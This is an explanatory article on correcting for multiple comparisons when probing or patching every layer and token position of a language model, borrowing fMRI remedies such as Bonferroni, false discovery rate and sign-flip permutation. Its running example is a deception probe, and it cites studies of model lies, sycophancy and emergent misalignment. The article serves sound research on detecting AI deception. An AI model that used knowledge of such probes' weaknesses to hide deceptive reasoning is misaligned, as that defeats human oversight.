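# Correcting for multiple comparisons when scanning a language model's layers and token positions

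## What a layer and position scan is and why its best result misleads

A language model predicts what comes next in a text through a long series of internal computations. Interpretability researchers often want to know where in those computations the model represents a given piece of information, such as that a sentence is in French or that the answer it is about to give is false. A common method is to run the same test at every layer of the model and every position in the text, then report the place with the strongest result. Such a scan contains hundreds or thousands of tests, and some of them will look like discoveries by chance alone. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Brain imaging researchers have dealt with it since the early 1990s, and most of the remedies for a scan of a language model come from their field.

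### Layers, positions and two ways to test them

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token gets a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers, 32 in a small model and 80 in a larger one. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model this way.

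A layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel and bring in information from earlier positions, so position 7 can depend on positions 1 to 6 but not on position 8. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property of the text from the model's activations, the internal values at a given layer and position. Researchers collect activations from texts with and without the property, fit the probe on some of them and score it on the rest. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A high score means that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show that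 the model uses that information.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts to "Paris", that one activation was enough to change the answer. If it stays at "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

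Neither method specifies which layer or position to test, so researchers test them all. The results form a grid, usually shown as a heat map with layers on one axis and token positions on the other. Each cell is one tested location, which can also be an attention head. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a probe on every head of a model to tell true answers from false ones. They reported that the best probe, on the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data.

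In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7b-instruct questions, marked its answers right or wrong, and trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones at every layer and at every position from the end of the question to the end of the reply. The signal was strong just after the question, faded as the reply went on, and peaked at the tokens of the answer itself ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut), mostly in the middle and later layers. On trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the exact answer.

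Lies are the harder case, and they are a reason to look inside the model. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and takes the model's belief to be whatever it asserts consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. In one of the paper's datasets, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. A lie and an honest denial can then use exactly the same words, so a reader of the transcript couldn't tell them apart. A probe might be able to, with one small calculation per reply, if someone has found a good layer to put it in.

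So researchers sweep the layers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, swept all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and chose layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and layer 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. Al Zami and colleagues swept 16 depths. They say that they chose two layers after seeing the results and that they did not correct their per-layer checks for multiple comparisons, so readers have to discount the results themselves. A reported peak can also influence which layer later studies choose. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) justifies choosing a deeper layer by citing an earlier study, which found that traces of deception are near chance in early layers and strongest in the middle.

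### A scan with nothing in it

In a hypothetical scan, a researcher has 40 pairs of prompts, each pair written independently of the others. The prompts in a pair differ only in their opening instruction, which is to be honest in one and to deceive in the other. The 20 tokens after the instruction are identical, so the two prompts can be compared position by position. The model has 32 layers, which makes 32 × 20 = 640 cells, one for each layer and position. For each cell, the researcher already has a deception probe trained on other prompts. They subtract the probe's score on the honest prompt from its score on the deceptive one, which gives 40 differences per cell, and test whether the true average difference is zero.

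Now suppose that it is zero everywhere, because the probes pick up nothing that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

The test at each cell yields a p-value. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) defines this as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. Here the model is the null hypothesis that the true average difference at the cell is zero, and the summary is the t statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error. With 40 pairs, a t statistic above 2.02 or below −2.02 gives a p-value below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time when the true average difference is zero.

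A map of this empty scan that colours every cell with p below 0.05 will show 32 coloured cells on average, which is 5% of the 640. The average is the same whether or not the cells are independent, but the count in a single scan can be far from 32 because neighbouring cells tend to give false positives together.

The cell with the smallest p-value is more misleading than the coloured cells in general. If the 640 tests were independent, the smallest p-value in a scan with no real effects would fall below 0.0011 half the time. A result such as "Layer 11, last token, p = 0.001" is therefore ordinary for the best of 640 cells, though it looks like solid evidence when an abstract reports it alone. The p-value is correct if the researcher chose the cell in advance, but not if they chose it for having the smallest p-value.

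### Two error rates for a whole scan

One remedy is to control the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. *Controlling the familywise error rate in functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Hayasaka, 2003) treats it as the standard measure for brain images, which may involve 100,000 correlated tests. The simplest way to keep the rate at or below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. In the invented scan, each cell must then reach p below 0.05/640, about 0.00008. The correction works whether or not the cells are independent, because the chance that at least one of 640 events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, and 640 × 0.05/640 is 0.05.

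The Bonferroni correction makes the test miss more real effects. It raises the threshold for t from 2.02 to about 4.4, so the average difference at a cell must reach 0.70 standard deviations instead of 0.32. A real effect of half a standard deviation would pass the uncorrected test 87% of the time and the Bonferroni test about 14% of the time.

A researcher who can tolerate a few errors may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced this rate and a procedure for controlling it in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. They showed that it equals the familywise error rate when every null hypothesis is true and is smaller otherwise. The two rates are equal in the first case because every discovery is false, so the share of false positives is 100% whenever any result is declared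 significant.

The two rates come apart once the scan contains something. Suppose that 60 of the 640 cells hold a real effect of half a standard deviation and the other 580 hold none. If the cells vary independently, the expected results are roughly these:

| Rule | Real cells found, of 60 | False cells |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected, p < 0.05 | 52 | 29 |
| False discovery rate at 5% | 28 | 1 |
| Bonferroni, familywise error rate at 5% | 8 | 0.05 |

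More than a third of the uncorrected map is false, and a reader cannot tell which parts. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, found the same ordering in a simulated image of 100 by 100 points with a square of real signal in the middle. The uncorrected test found 80% of the signal, control of the false discovery rate found 54%, and Bonferroni found 16%. They insist that a paper report an error rate for the whole image, but they don't require a particular method. A researcher who worries about missing effects can set that rate at 10% and say so.

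Both rates depend on which tests count as the family, and there is no mathematical rule for choosing it. If the researcher runs the invented scan on three models, the family might be the 640 tests on one model or all 1,920. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how language models give way under pushback, applied Holm's method, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni, to several groupings of its tests. One result, with a p-value of 0.0059, passed in a family of the main hypotheses but failed in a family of every contrast in the paper. The study discloses this and argues for the smaller family. A researcher who fixes the family before running the scan doesn't have to defend the choice afterwards.

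### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, measures the activity of nerve cells indirectly. Active tissue uses more energy and draws in more oxygen-rich blood, which raises the signal in the scanner. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Soares, Magalhães and colleagues, 2016) explains that this rise peaks five or six seconds after the stimulus. The image consists of voxels, small blocks of tissue a few millimetres across. A typical analysis runs one test per voxel, for instance on whether the signal was higher while the subject looked at pictures than during rest, and produces a statistical map of the brain. This map resembles a grid of layers and positions, although a typical fMRI image has about 130,000 voxels and the invented scan has 640 cells.

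Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, ran such an analysis on a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling, alternating ten seconds of pictures with twelve seconds of rest. Then they compared the signal during the pictures with the signal during rest. They used a threshold of p < 0.001, fifty times stricter than the usual 5%, and required active voxels to be in groups of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were classed as active, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. The later journal version adds a second, smaller region in the spinal column.

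About eight of the 8,064 voxels should have p-values below 0.001 by chance alone, and false positives in a smoothed image come in clumps, so sixteen is not very surprising. The researchers then repeated the analysis twice, once controlling the false discovery rate and once controlling the familywise error rate. No voxel survived either correction, even when they relaxed the allowed error rate from 5% to 25%.

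The salmon study had a single subject, as Bennett, Wolford and Miller concede, so it cannot show how many published findings were false. It does show that a strict threshold cannot replace a correction, because p < 0.001 can be expected to produce far more false positives in 130,000 voxels than in 8,000. Correction has since become more common in fMRI research. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, found that 95.6% of 388 studies from 2017 corrected for multiple comparisons. An earlier survey that Yeung cites found no formal correction in 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, though other surveys of that period, limited to leading journals, put the figure at 19% and 6%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the same problem in language models, with apparent effects in an uncorrected grid even though the network has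 random weights and has learned nothing.

### Three claims that a scan may support

Even a corrected map may support a weaker claim than the one written about it. The weakest claim is that at least one of the 640 cells distinguishes deceptive prompts from honest ones. A single test of the whole scan can establish this without identifying which cell is responsible. That is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether the model contains any readable trace of deception.

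Claiming an effect at a particular cell, such as layer 11 at the last token, requires a stronger guarantee than claiming an effect somewhere in the scan. The threshold must limit false positives at cells with no effect even when other cells have real effects. Bonferroni's threshold does this. Under suitable conditions, a less conservative threshold based on the maximum statistic, the largest value anywhere in the scan, does too.

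Readers tend to remember the result as a comparison, that the model represents deception *at layer 11* as opposed to elsewhere. No threshold applied cell by cell can support that. Suppose the t statistic at the last token is 4.6 in layer 11 and 4.2 in layer 14, and the corrected threshold is 4.4. The map shows the first cell coloured and the second blank, although their values are nearly equal. *Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example from fMRI. A conventional map showed a single active cluster, on the right side of the brain. A map that also displayed the values below the threshold showed far more symmetrical activity, though it was still somewhat larger on the right.

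The remedy is to compare the two layers directly. In the invented scan, the researcher would put the two layers' differences on a common scale, subtract layer 14's from layer 11's within each prompt pair, and test whether the average of the 40 results differs from zero. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) does this with layers of GPT-2 and Mistral used to predict people's brain activity. For every pair of layers and each of 416 brain regions, it calculates each participant's difference in prediction accuracy, then compares the average difference with the averages produced by randomly flipping the signs of those differences.

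Without such a test, a peak is weak evidence about location. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 for deception, but every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000. Layer 12 is therefore a good place for a probe, but not clearly better than the others. They also suggest, from the order of their three peaks, that more complex behaviours become readable in later layers. The deception scores weaken this inference, because they are still almost perfect at layer 20, past the sycophancy peak at layer 19. Closely related measurements can also peak at different layers. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compared two related grammatical contrasts in 13 models and found that they peaked at different layers in every model. It calls reporting only the peak "opportunistic" and instead gives the fraction of layers at which each effect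 holds after correction.

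## How neighbouring layers and positions depend on one another

Although cells in a real scan are correlated, some of the calculations for the invented scan treated its 640 cells as independent. All 640 t statistics come from one model and the same 40 prompt pairs, and if the researcher wrote 40 new pairs, the values at layers 11 and 12 would probably rise or fall together. A correction has to account for this correlation, which the researcher can estimate from the scan itself by correlating the 40 differences at one cell with the 40 differences at another.

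### Why results at different cells rise and fall together

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector after layer 12 is the vector after layer 11 plus layer 12's output. Suppose a probe reads the same direction at every layer, and each layer adds an independent contribution with a tenth of the variance that the reading had at layer 1. The readings at layers 1 and 2 then correlate at 0.95, and those at layers 1 and 11 at 0.71. Layers 11 and 12 correlate at 0.98, more than layers 1 and 2, because the same added variance is a smaller share of the total variance by then.

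Later layers can also cancel what earlier layers added. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct play both sides of conversations between characters ranging from a high-school student to a professor. They trained probes to read the speaker's own level of expertise and the partner's. Accuracy for the speaker's level stayed above 0.60 at every layer they sampled, while accuracy for the partner's level peaked at 0.79 at layer 8 and fell to near chance by layer 40. Dependence between layers may therefore extend further for one property than for another in the same model.

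Attention carries information between token positions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". These heads work at the last token and copy what they attend to, and on average 0.58 of their attention goes to the correct name, Mary. Anything unusual at Mary's position can therefore also appear at the last token.

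The shared prompts would make cells depend on one another even if the layers had nothing else in common. If one deceptive prompt happens to be worded more clumsily than its honest partner, the wording can shift the measured difference at hundreds of cells. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows how much of a probe's accuracy can come from the prompts. Its main probe, on a 70-billion-parameter model, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.866. An identical probe on a small model that had never produced the responses being classified still reached 0.72, because the prompts behind one kind of response were more ambiguous and both models represented that ambiguity.

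### How similar the layers of real models are

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) ran 1,000 text samples through Llama 3.1 8B and correlated each component of the residual stream at the last token with the same component half a layer later. The correlations were above 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth, as in the calculation above.

Layers far apart can be similar too. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) compared every pair of layers in 13 models using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when texts with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in the other. For four of the models, the table gives the number of pairs that scored at least 0.8.

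| Model | Adjacent layers | All other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) |
| Mistral-7B | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 (39%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) |

In 12 of the 13 models Usama and Jung studied, the share of pairs that are similar is higher for adjacent layers than for non-adjacent ones. In the other model, Gemma-2-2B, every pair reaches a similarity of 0.8. Usama and Jung emphasise that there are 3.6 to 15.9 times as many similar non-adjacent pairs as similar adjacent pairs, but these models have 11 to 23 times as many non-adjacent pairs overall. The layers also form blocks, so similarity doesn't always fall with distance. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 resemble layers 19 to 27 more than they resemble the middle layers.

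The scores are probably somewhat inflated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA is well above zero even for unrelated data when the vectors have many components and there are few texts. Usama and Jung used 512 texts, and the vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 components. For two unrelated sets of pure noise of that size, the expected score is about 4,096/(4,096 + 512), or 0.89. The inflation in real activations must be much smaller, since Mistral-7B's vectors also have 4,096 components and most of its non-adjacent pairs score below 0.8.

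CKA compares whole vectors, whereas a scan usually reads one property from them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one such property, how much Gemma-3-27B prefers a given task, at 20 layers and two token positions near the end of the prompt. Accuracy formed a plateau from layer 26 to layer 35. Among the later layers, neighbouring probes pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a probe trained at one layer worked well at another. Early probes were almost at right angles to late ones. On this plateau, the two positions gave nearly indistinguishable results, so a scan that includes both runs almost the same test twice.

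### Patching several layers at once smooths the map

Some methods add further dependence between neighbouring results. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It then restores the original activations at one layer and token position to see whether the model recovers the answer. In practice, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) explains, researchers restore several adjacent layers together. With a window of three layers, the value plotted at layer 15 reflects layers 14, 15 and 16. With a window of ten, the values plotted at adjacent layers share nine of their ten restored layers.

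Brain imaging researchers do something similar when they smooth an image with a spatial filter, which replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. If single-layer effects were independent and a window of ten layers averaged them, neighbouring windows would correlate at 0.9, and only windows at least ten layers apart would be uncorrelated. A single layer could therefore produce a bump ten layers wide on such a map.

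*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which patches windows of two and four layers, points out that each window's result comes from a new run of the model and is neither the sum nor the average of the single-layer effects. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared restoring the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons in a sliding window with restoring them one layer at a time and adding up the effects over the same layers. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the sliding window's peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

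Window patching can make a weak peak look strong, whereas a spatial filter flattens a narrow peak as it widens it. Zhang and Nanda suggest that window patching may have this effect because restoring a whole window stops corrupted information from flowing through it, or because several layers together do something that none of them does alone. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared single layers with windows of three and found the same overall pattern.

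Patching more token positions at once can also smooth the curve across layers. *CRAFT* (2026) tried this on medical vision-language models and attributed the smoother curves mainly to patching too much, since the wider patches did not locate the effect any better.

### How layers and positions differ from voxels

In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate CKA between 11 sites in every layer and treat the resulting matrix as the counterpart of functional connectivity, the pattern of correlated activity among brain regions. When they compared models before and after training in reasoning, the largest differences were within limited spans of neighbouring layers, much as activity in a brain image appears in patches. But the two kinds of map differ in several ways that matter for correction.

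Information in a language model passes only from earlier layers to later ones, and attention carries it only from earlier token positions to later ones, whereas brain regions can influence each other in both directions. A chance disturbance early in the grid can therefore spread to many later cells, while one in the last layer stays in that layer.

Distance is also a less reliable guide to similarity in a model than in a brain image. Nearby voxels are usually more alike than distant ones, although the correlation extends farther than some standard methods assume. In a model, one step between layers can be a large change early on and a small one later, and early and late layers can resemble each other more than either resembles the middle layers. A single smoothness estimate for the whole grid would therefore be wrong for some parts of it.

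Attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, and the model would work identically if heads 7 and 8 swapped places. A cluster of adjacent heads in a layer therefore means nothing. Heads in the same layer do share a depth, however, so *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffles head labels only within each layer when it tests whether one type of head differs from the rest.

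Token positions must be aligned across prompts before a scan can compare them. Brains differ in shape, so researchers warp each one to a common template, which puts a given voxel at roughly the same anatomical place in every subject. The seventh token after an instruction has no fixed role of this kind. In the invented scan, it is the same token in both prompts of a pair, but it may be a verb in one pair and a comma in the next. Because the t-test averages over all 40 pairs, an effect tied to verbs would be split across several columns of the map and look weaker in each.

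The remedy is to align positions by their role. Orgad and colleagues did this when they compared the exact answer with the last token of the reply, and Okamoto and Sarti read activations just before the model starts its next turn. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures position in words and adds up the scores of each word's tokens. It also slides a ten-word window along the text so that every word occupies every position in turn, because otherwise a difference between positions might only reflect the kinds of word that tend to appear there.

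The importance of even a well-aligned position changes from layer to layer. In the four models that Rahimi and colleagues studied, the last two of the ten words accounted for about 30 to 40% of the importance for the next prediction in early layers. In the final layer, the last word alone accounted for nearly all of it.

### What dependence does to false positives

The effect is easy to calculate in an extreme case. Suppose there is nothing to find at one token position in the invented scan, and the 32 layers there form four independent blocks of eight, with identical results within each block. The 32 tests then give only four independent results.

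Bonferroni still keeps the familywise error rate below 5%, as it does under any kind of dependence. But it divides 5% by 32 when dividing by 4 would be enough, so the actual error rate is only 0.6%. The larger divisor raises the threshold for t from 2.62 to 3.40, which lowers the chance of detecting a real effect of half a standard deviation from about 70% to 42%.

Without a correction, dependence between layers changes how false positives are grouped, but not how many to expect. At p < 0.05, a researcher scanning 32 layers should expect an average of 1.6 false positives whether or not the layers are independent. If they are independent, 81% of scans with no real effect will contain at least one false positive, usually isolated or scattered among the other layers. If the layers instead form four independent blocks of eight, with identical results within each block, only 19% of such scans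 will contain any, but each of those will have at least eight side by side. A reader could easily mistake eight neighbouring layers for eight separate confirmations, although they all reflect the same chance result.

Real signals also appear in runs of neighbouring layers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76, and every layer from 4 onward beat its own comparison with shuffled labels. One would expect a real signal in a residual stream to produce a long run like this, but the run is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent successes.

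### Estimating the effective number of tests

If 32 tests give only four different answers, it seems reasonable to divide 5% by four rather than 32. Geneticists have several formulas for estimating this effective number of tests, because neighbouring variants on a chromosome are also correlated. *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* (Cinar and Viechtbauer, 2022) reviews four of them. All four start from the eigenvalues of the tests' correlation matrix. There is one eigenvalue per test, and together they add up to the number of tests. If the tests are independent, every eigenvalue is 1. If the tests are all identical, one eigenvalue equals the number of tests and the others are 0. In the four-block case, four eigenvalues are 8 and the other 28 are 0.

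Nyholt's formula uses the variance of the eigenvalues, Var(λ). For M tests, the effective number is

M_eff = 1 + (M − 1) × (1 − Var(λ)/M).

Here M is 32 and the variance is 224/31, or about 7.23, so the formula gives 25. The formula is correct when the tests are all independent or all identical, but the true answer here is 4.

Li and Ji's formula counts one test for every eigenvalue of at least 1, then adds the fractional part of every eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue of 8 contributes one test and each 0 contributes none, so the total is 4, which is correct. But a small change in the correlations can double the estimate. If the correlation within each block is 0.99 instead of 1, the largest eigenvalue in a block drops from 8 to 7.93 and contributes 1.93 tests. The other seven contribute 0.07 in total, so each block counts as 2 tests and the estimate becomes 8.

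Such formulas can still work well in practice. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that Li and Ji's estimate agreed well with simulations of genetic data. Brain imaging researchers use effective numbers for small sets of measures. For example, *Adolescent behavioral and neural reward sensitivity* estimated four effective comparisons and set its threshold at 0.05/4.

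A scan of a language model is harder to correct because it often has far more cells than prompt pairs. A 640 × 640 correlation matrix estimated from 40 pairs can have at most 39 eigenvalues above zero, whatever the true dependence between cells. If all 640 cells were independent, Li and Ji's formula would give an effective number of tests of about 58, and dividing 5% by 58 would produce a familywise error rate of about 42%. Nyholt's formula would give about 624, which is nearly right. Because each formula works in cases where the other fails, the researcher would have to know the true dependence to choose between them.

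The effective number of tests also depends on the threshold, because correlated cells behave more like independent tests as the threshold rises. Suppose the results at two cells each follow a standard normal distribution and correlate at 0.8. When one exceeds 2, the other also does 43% of the time, but when one exceeds 4, the other also does only 16% of the time.

Resampling makes that estimate unnecessary. In the invented scan, the researcher can pick prompt pairs at random, reverse the sign of each chosen pair's differences at all 640 cells, and recalculate the whole map. Repeating this thousands of times shows what maps chance produces, and reversing all of a pair's cells together preserves the dependence between them. Gröger and colleagues use the same principle when searching for the most similar layers of two models. They shuffle which texts correspond and recalculate the highest similarity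 each time, so the comparison accounts for having searched many layers.

Cinar and Viechtbauer report that permutation is often considered the "gold standard" but that it needs the raw data and a lot of computing. Neither is much of an obstacle here, since the researcher has the data and can reuse the stored differences without running the model again. But the sign flips are valid only if the 40 pairs are independent and both signs are equally likely under the null hypothesis.

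## Choosing the independent units and the null hypothesis

The 40 prompt pairs in the hypothetical scan count as 40 separate pieces of evidence only if the researcher wrote each pair from scratch. If they wrote eight scenarios and reworded each one five times, they have closer to eight. Shuffling won't reveal this difference, so the researcher has to decide beforehand which items are independent and what null hypothesis about them to test.

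### What the researcher sampled

Data from a language model are usually nested. Several prompts share a template, which is a sentence with blanks for names or facts. The researcher may ask several questions about each prompt, the model may write several replies to each question, and each reply contains many tokens. Items that share a template or a prompt tend to give similar results. The independent unit is the smallest item that the researcher sampled independently of the others.

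*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts an evaluation prompt, together with its paraphrases and every reply the model generated from it, as one independent unit. One battery of 195 prompt identifiers contains only 75 such units. For one measurement, treating every row of data as independent would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. The choice of unit hardly affects the estimates. One contrast differs by about 3% between the two ways of counting, so a reader who looks only at effect sizes would not notice the inflated sample size.

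The right unit also depends on the claim. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which follows a model's choice between two names during training, uses prompts that share templates. It calculates its main confidence intervals with a nested bootstrap, which draws templates at random with replacement, then draws items within each chosen template, and repeats this 10,000 times. These intervals allow for the possibility that other templates would have given different results. But the experiments have only three or four templates, and three templates drawn with replacement can form only ten combinations, however many times the draw is repeated. The paper therefore also reports intervals that resample only items, and it does not rely on either kind alone.

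### Many prompts on one model

A scan of one model with 40 prompt pairs is like an fMRI study of one person with 40 trials. The study can show that this person's brain responds differently to faces and houses. More trials make that conclusion firmer, but they don't show whether other people's brains do the same. To generalise to people, researchers summarise each person's trials and test whether the effect holds across people. The equivalent for language models is to summarise each model's results over the prompts and test whether the effect holds across models.

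*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses separate tests for claims about a trained model and claims about an architecture. To test whether a direction in the activations matters to a trained model, Jiang deletes it and compares the damage with that from deleting 500 random directions at the same layer of the same model. To test whether a component matters to an architecture, Jiang trains several copies with the component and several without it, each from its own random seed, and compares the two groups with a t-test. Each trained copy is one independent unit in this second test, which compares four copies against four on two tasks and eight against four on a third.

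Copies of the same architecture can differ a great deal. In one of Jiang's experiments, four copies of a small model learned to track whether a string of bits contained an odd number of ones. Jiang then deleted the directions from which a probe could read the answer. The copies lost an average of 46% of their accuracy above chance, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, and one copy lost nothing. Scanning only that copy would have led to a different conclusion from scanning the others, no matter how many prompts were used.

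Open-weight models are not independent samples either. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studies twelve models from five laboratories and points out that models from the same laboratory share training data and design, so agreement among three sizes of Gemma is weaker evidence than agreement among models from three laboratories.

None of this matters to a researcher who wants to know only about the one model they are auditing. Prompts are then the right unit, and the report's conclusion should name the model instead of referring to "language models".

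### How related questions shrink a p-value

Suppose the researcher asks ten questions about each of the 40 pairs, which gives 400 differences at every cell, and any two differences from the same pair correlate at 0.5. The variance of their average is then larger than it would be for independent differences by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per pair and ρ is the correlation. Here the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. The 400 differences contain about as much information as 73 independent ones, and the usual standard error is too small by the square root of 5.5, about 2.35.

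If a correct test gives a p-value of 0.20, a t-test on the 400 differences gives about 0.002. At a cell with no effect, the t-test's p-value falls below 0.05 about 40% of the time, so an uncorrected map of the empty scan would have about 257 coloured cells instead of 32. The Bonferroni correction doesn't fix this, because it assumes that each p-value is correct.

Asking more questions per pair makes the error worse. With 100 questions per pair, 78% of the empty cells would reach p < 0.05, although the data would hold only as much information as 79 independent differences, up from 73. Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication.

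*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) first used a permutation test that treated 64 overlapping subsamples as independent, which produced p-values far below 0.05. The paper replaced that test with effect sizes calculated on larger units. Overlapping subsamples are an especially clear example of units that aren't independent, since a researcher can draw as many as they like from the same data.

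The invented scan can be corrected by averaging the ten differences within each pair and testing the 40 averages. The extra questions still help, because an average of ten differences varies less than a single difference. A sign-flip test must likewise flip all ten differences from a pair together. Flipping the 400 signs independently would destroy the correlation within pairs and give nearly the same wrong p-value as the t-test.

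### Shuffling labels

A permutation test compares the real result with results from shuffled data, so the shuffled data must be as likely as the real data when the null hypothesis is true. This condition, called exchangeability, means that the observations' joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014, *Permutation inference for the general linear model*). It is slightly weaker than independence, because observations that all correlate equally are still exchangeable. Exchangeability fails when observations resemble their neighbours more than they resemble distant observations. For this reason, Winkler and colleagues leave out successive measurements from a single person's fMRI scan, and a researcher should not shuffle the successive tokens of a single reply.

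The simplest scheme suits unpaired data. Suppose a model has written 300 honest replies and 100 deceptive ones, each to a different prompt. The researcher pools the 400 probe scores, assigns the label "deceptive" to 100 of them at random, recalculates the difference between the group averages, and repeats this many times. If the analysis trains the probe on the same labels, the researcher has to retrain it after each shuffle.

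This scheme tests whether the two groups have the same distribution, not only the same average. Suppose the averages are equal, but the 100 deceptive scores have three times the standard deviation of the 300 honest ones. Shuffling spreads the more variable scores over both groups, so it understates how much the difference between averages varies. The test would then reject at the 5% level about 20% of the time. With 200 scores in each group, the error rate would be close to 5%, which is a good reason to collect equal numbers.

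A third variable can also break exchangeability. If deceptive replies tend to be longer and length affects the probe's scores, the scores are not exchangeable even when deception has no effect. Winkler and colleagues recommend a procedure by Freedman and Lane here. The researcher regresses the scores on length alone, shuffles the residuals, and adds them to the scores predicted from length. The researcher then regresses these new scores on both length and deception. In their simulations this controlled false positives well, though the p-values are approximate because the effect of length is estimated.

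### Flipping the signs of paired differences

In a paired design, the researcher swaps the two labels within a pair instead of shuffling labels across the whole dataset. Swapping "honest" and "deceptive" flips the sign of the pair's difference d. Pairing removes whatever the two prompts share, such as their topic.

Two null hypotheses can justify the flips. Under the strict one, the two prompts of a pair are interchangeable for the measurement, so a difference of +0.3 is exactly as likely as one of −0.3. The weaker null hypothesis is that the average difference is zero. It allows the honest and deceptive scores to have different distributions, so the differences may be skewed, and the researcher has to assume separately that they are symmetric. Winkler and colleagues call this condition independent and symmetric errors. It doesn't require a normal distribution or the same variance in every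 pair.

Researchers usually have the weaker hypothesis in mind. The two instructions in the invented scan contain different words, which will affect the model's activations somehow. If a cell's scores differ only in being more variable after one instruction than after the other, the strict hypothesis is false, but this doesn't show that the cell's average score has anything to do with deception.

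### Shuffling within templates and families

Free shuffling gives misleading results when groups of observations differ for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose template A has 30 deceptive prompts and 10 honest ones, template B has 10 and 30, and template A's wording raises the score of each of its prompts by one point. The deceptive prompts then score half a point higher on average, and under free shuffling this difference counts as evidence of deception. If the researcher shuffles labels only within each template, every shuffled dataset contains the same half-point difference, so it no longer counts as evidence. Shuffling this way assumes only that prompts are exchangeable within a template.

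*Multi-level block permutation* distinguishes this within-block shuffling from whole-block shuffling, which moves or flips each group as one piece. Within-block shuffling supports conclusions about new prompts from the same templates. Conclusions about new templates require treating each template as the unit and flipping all its differences together.

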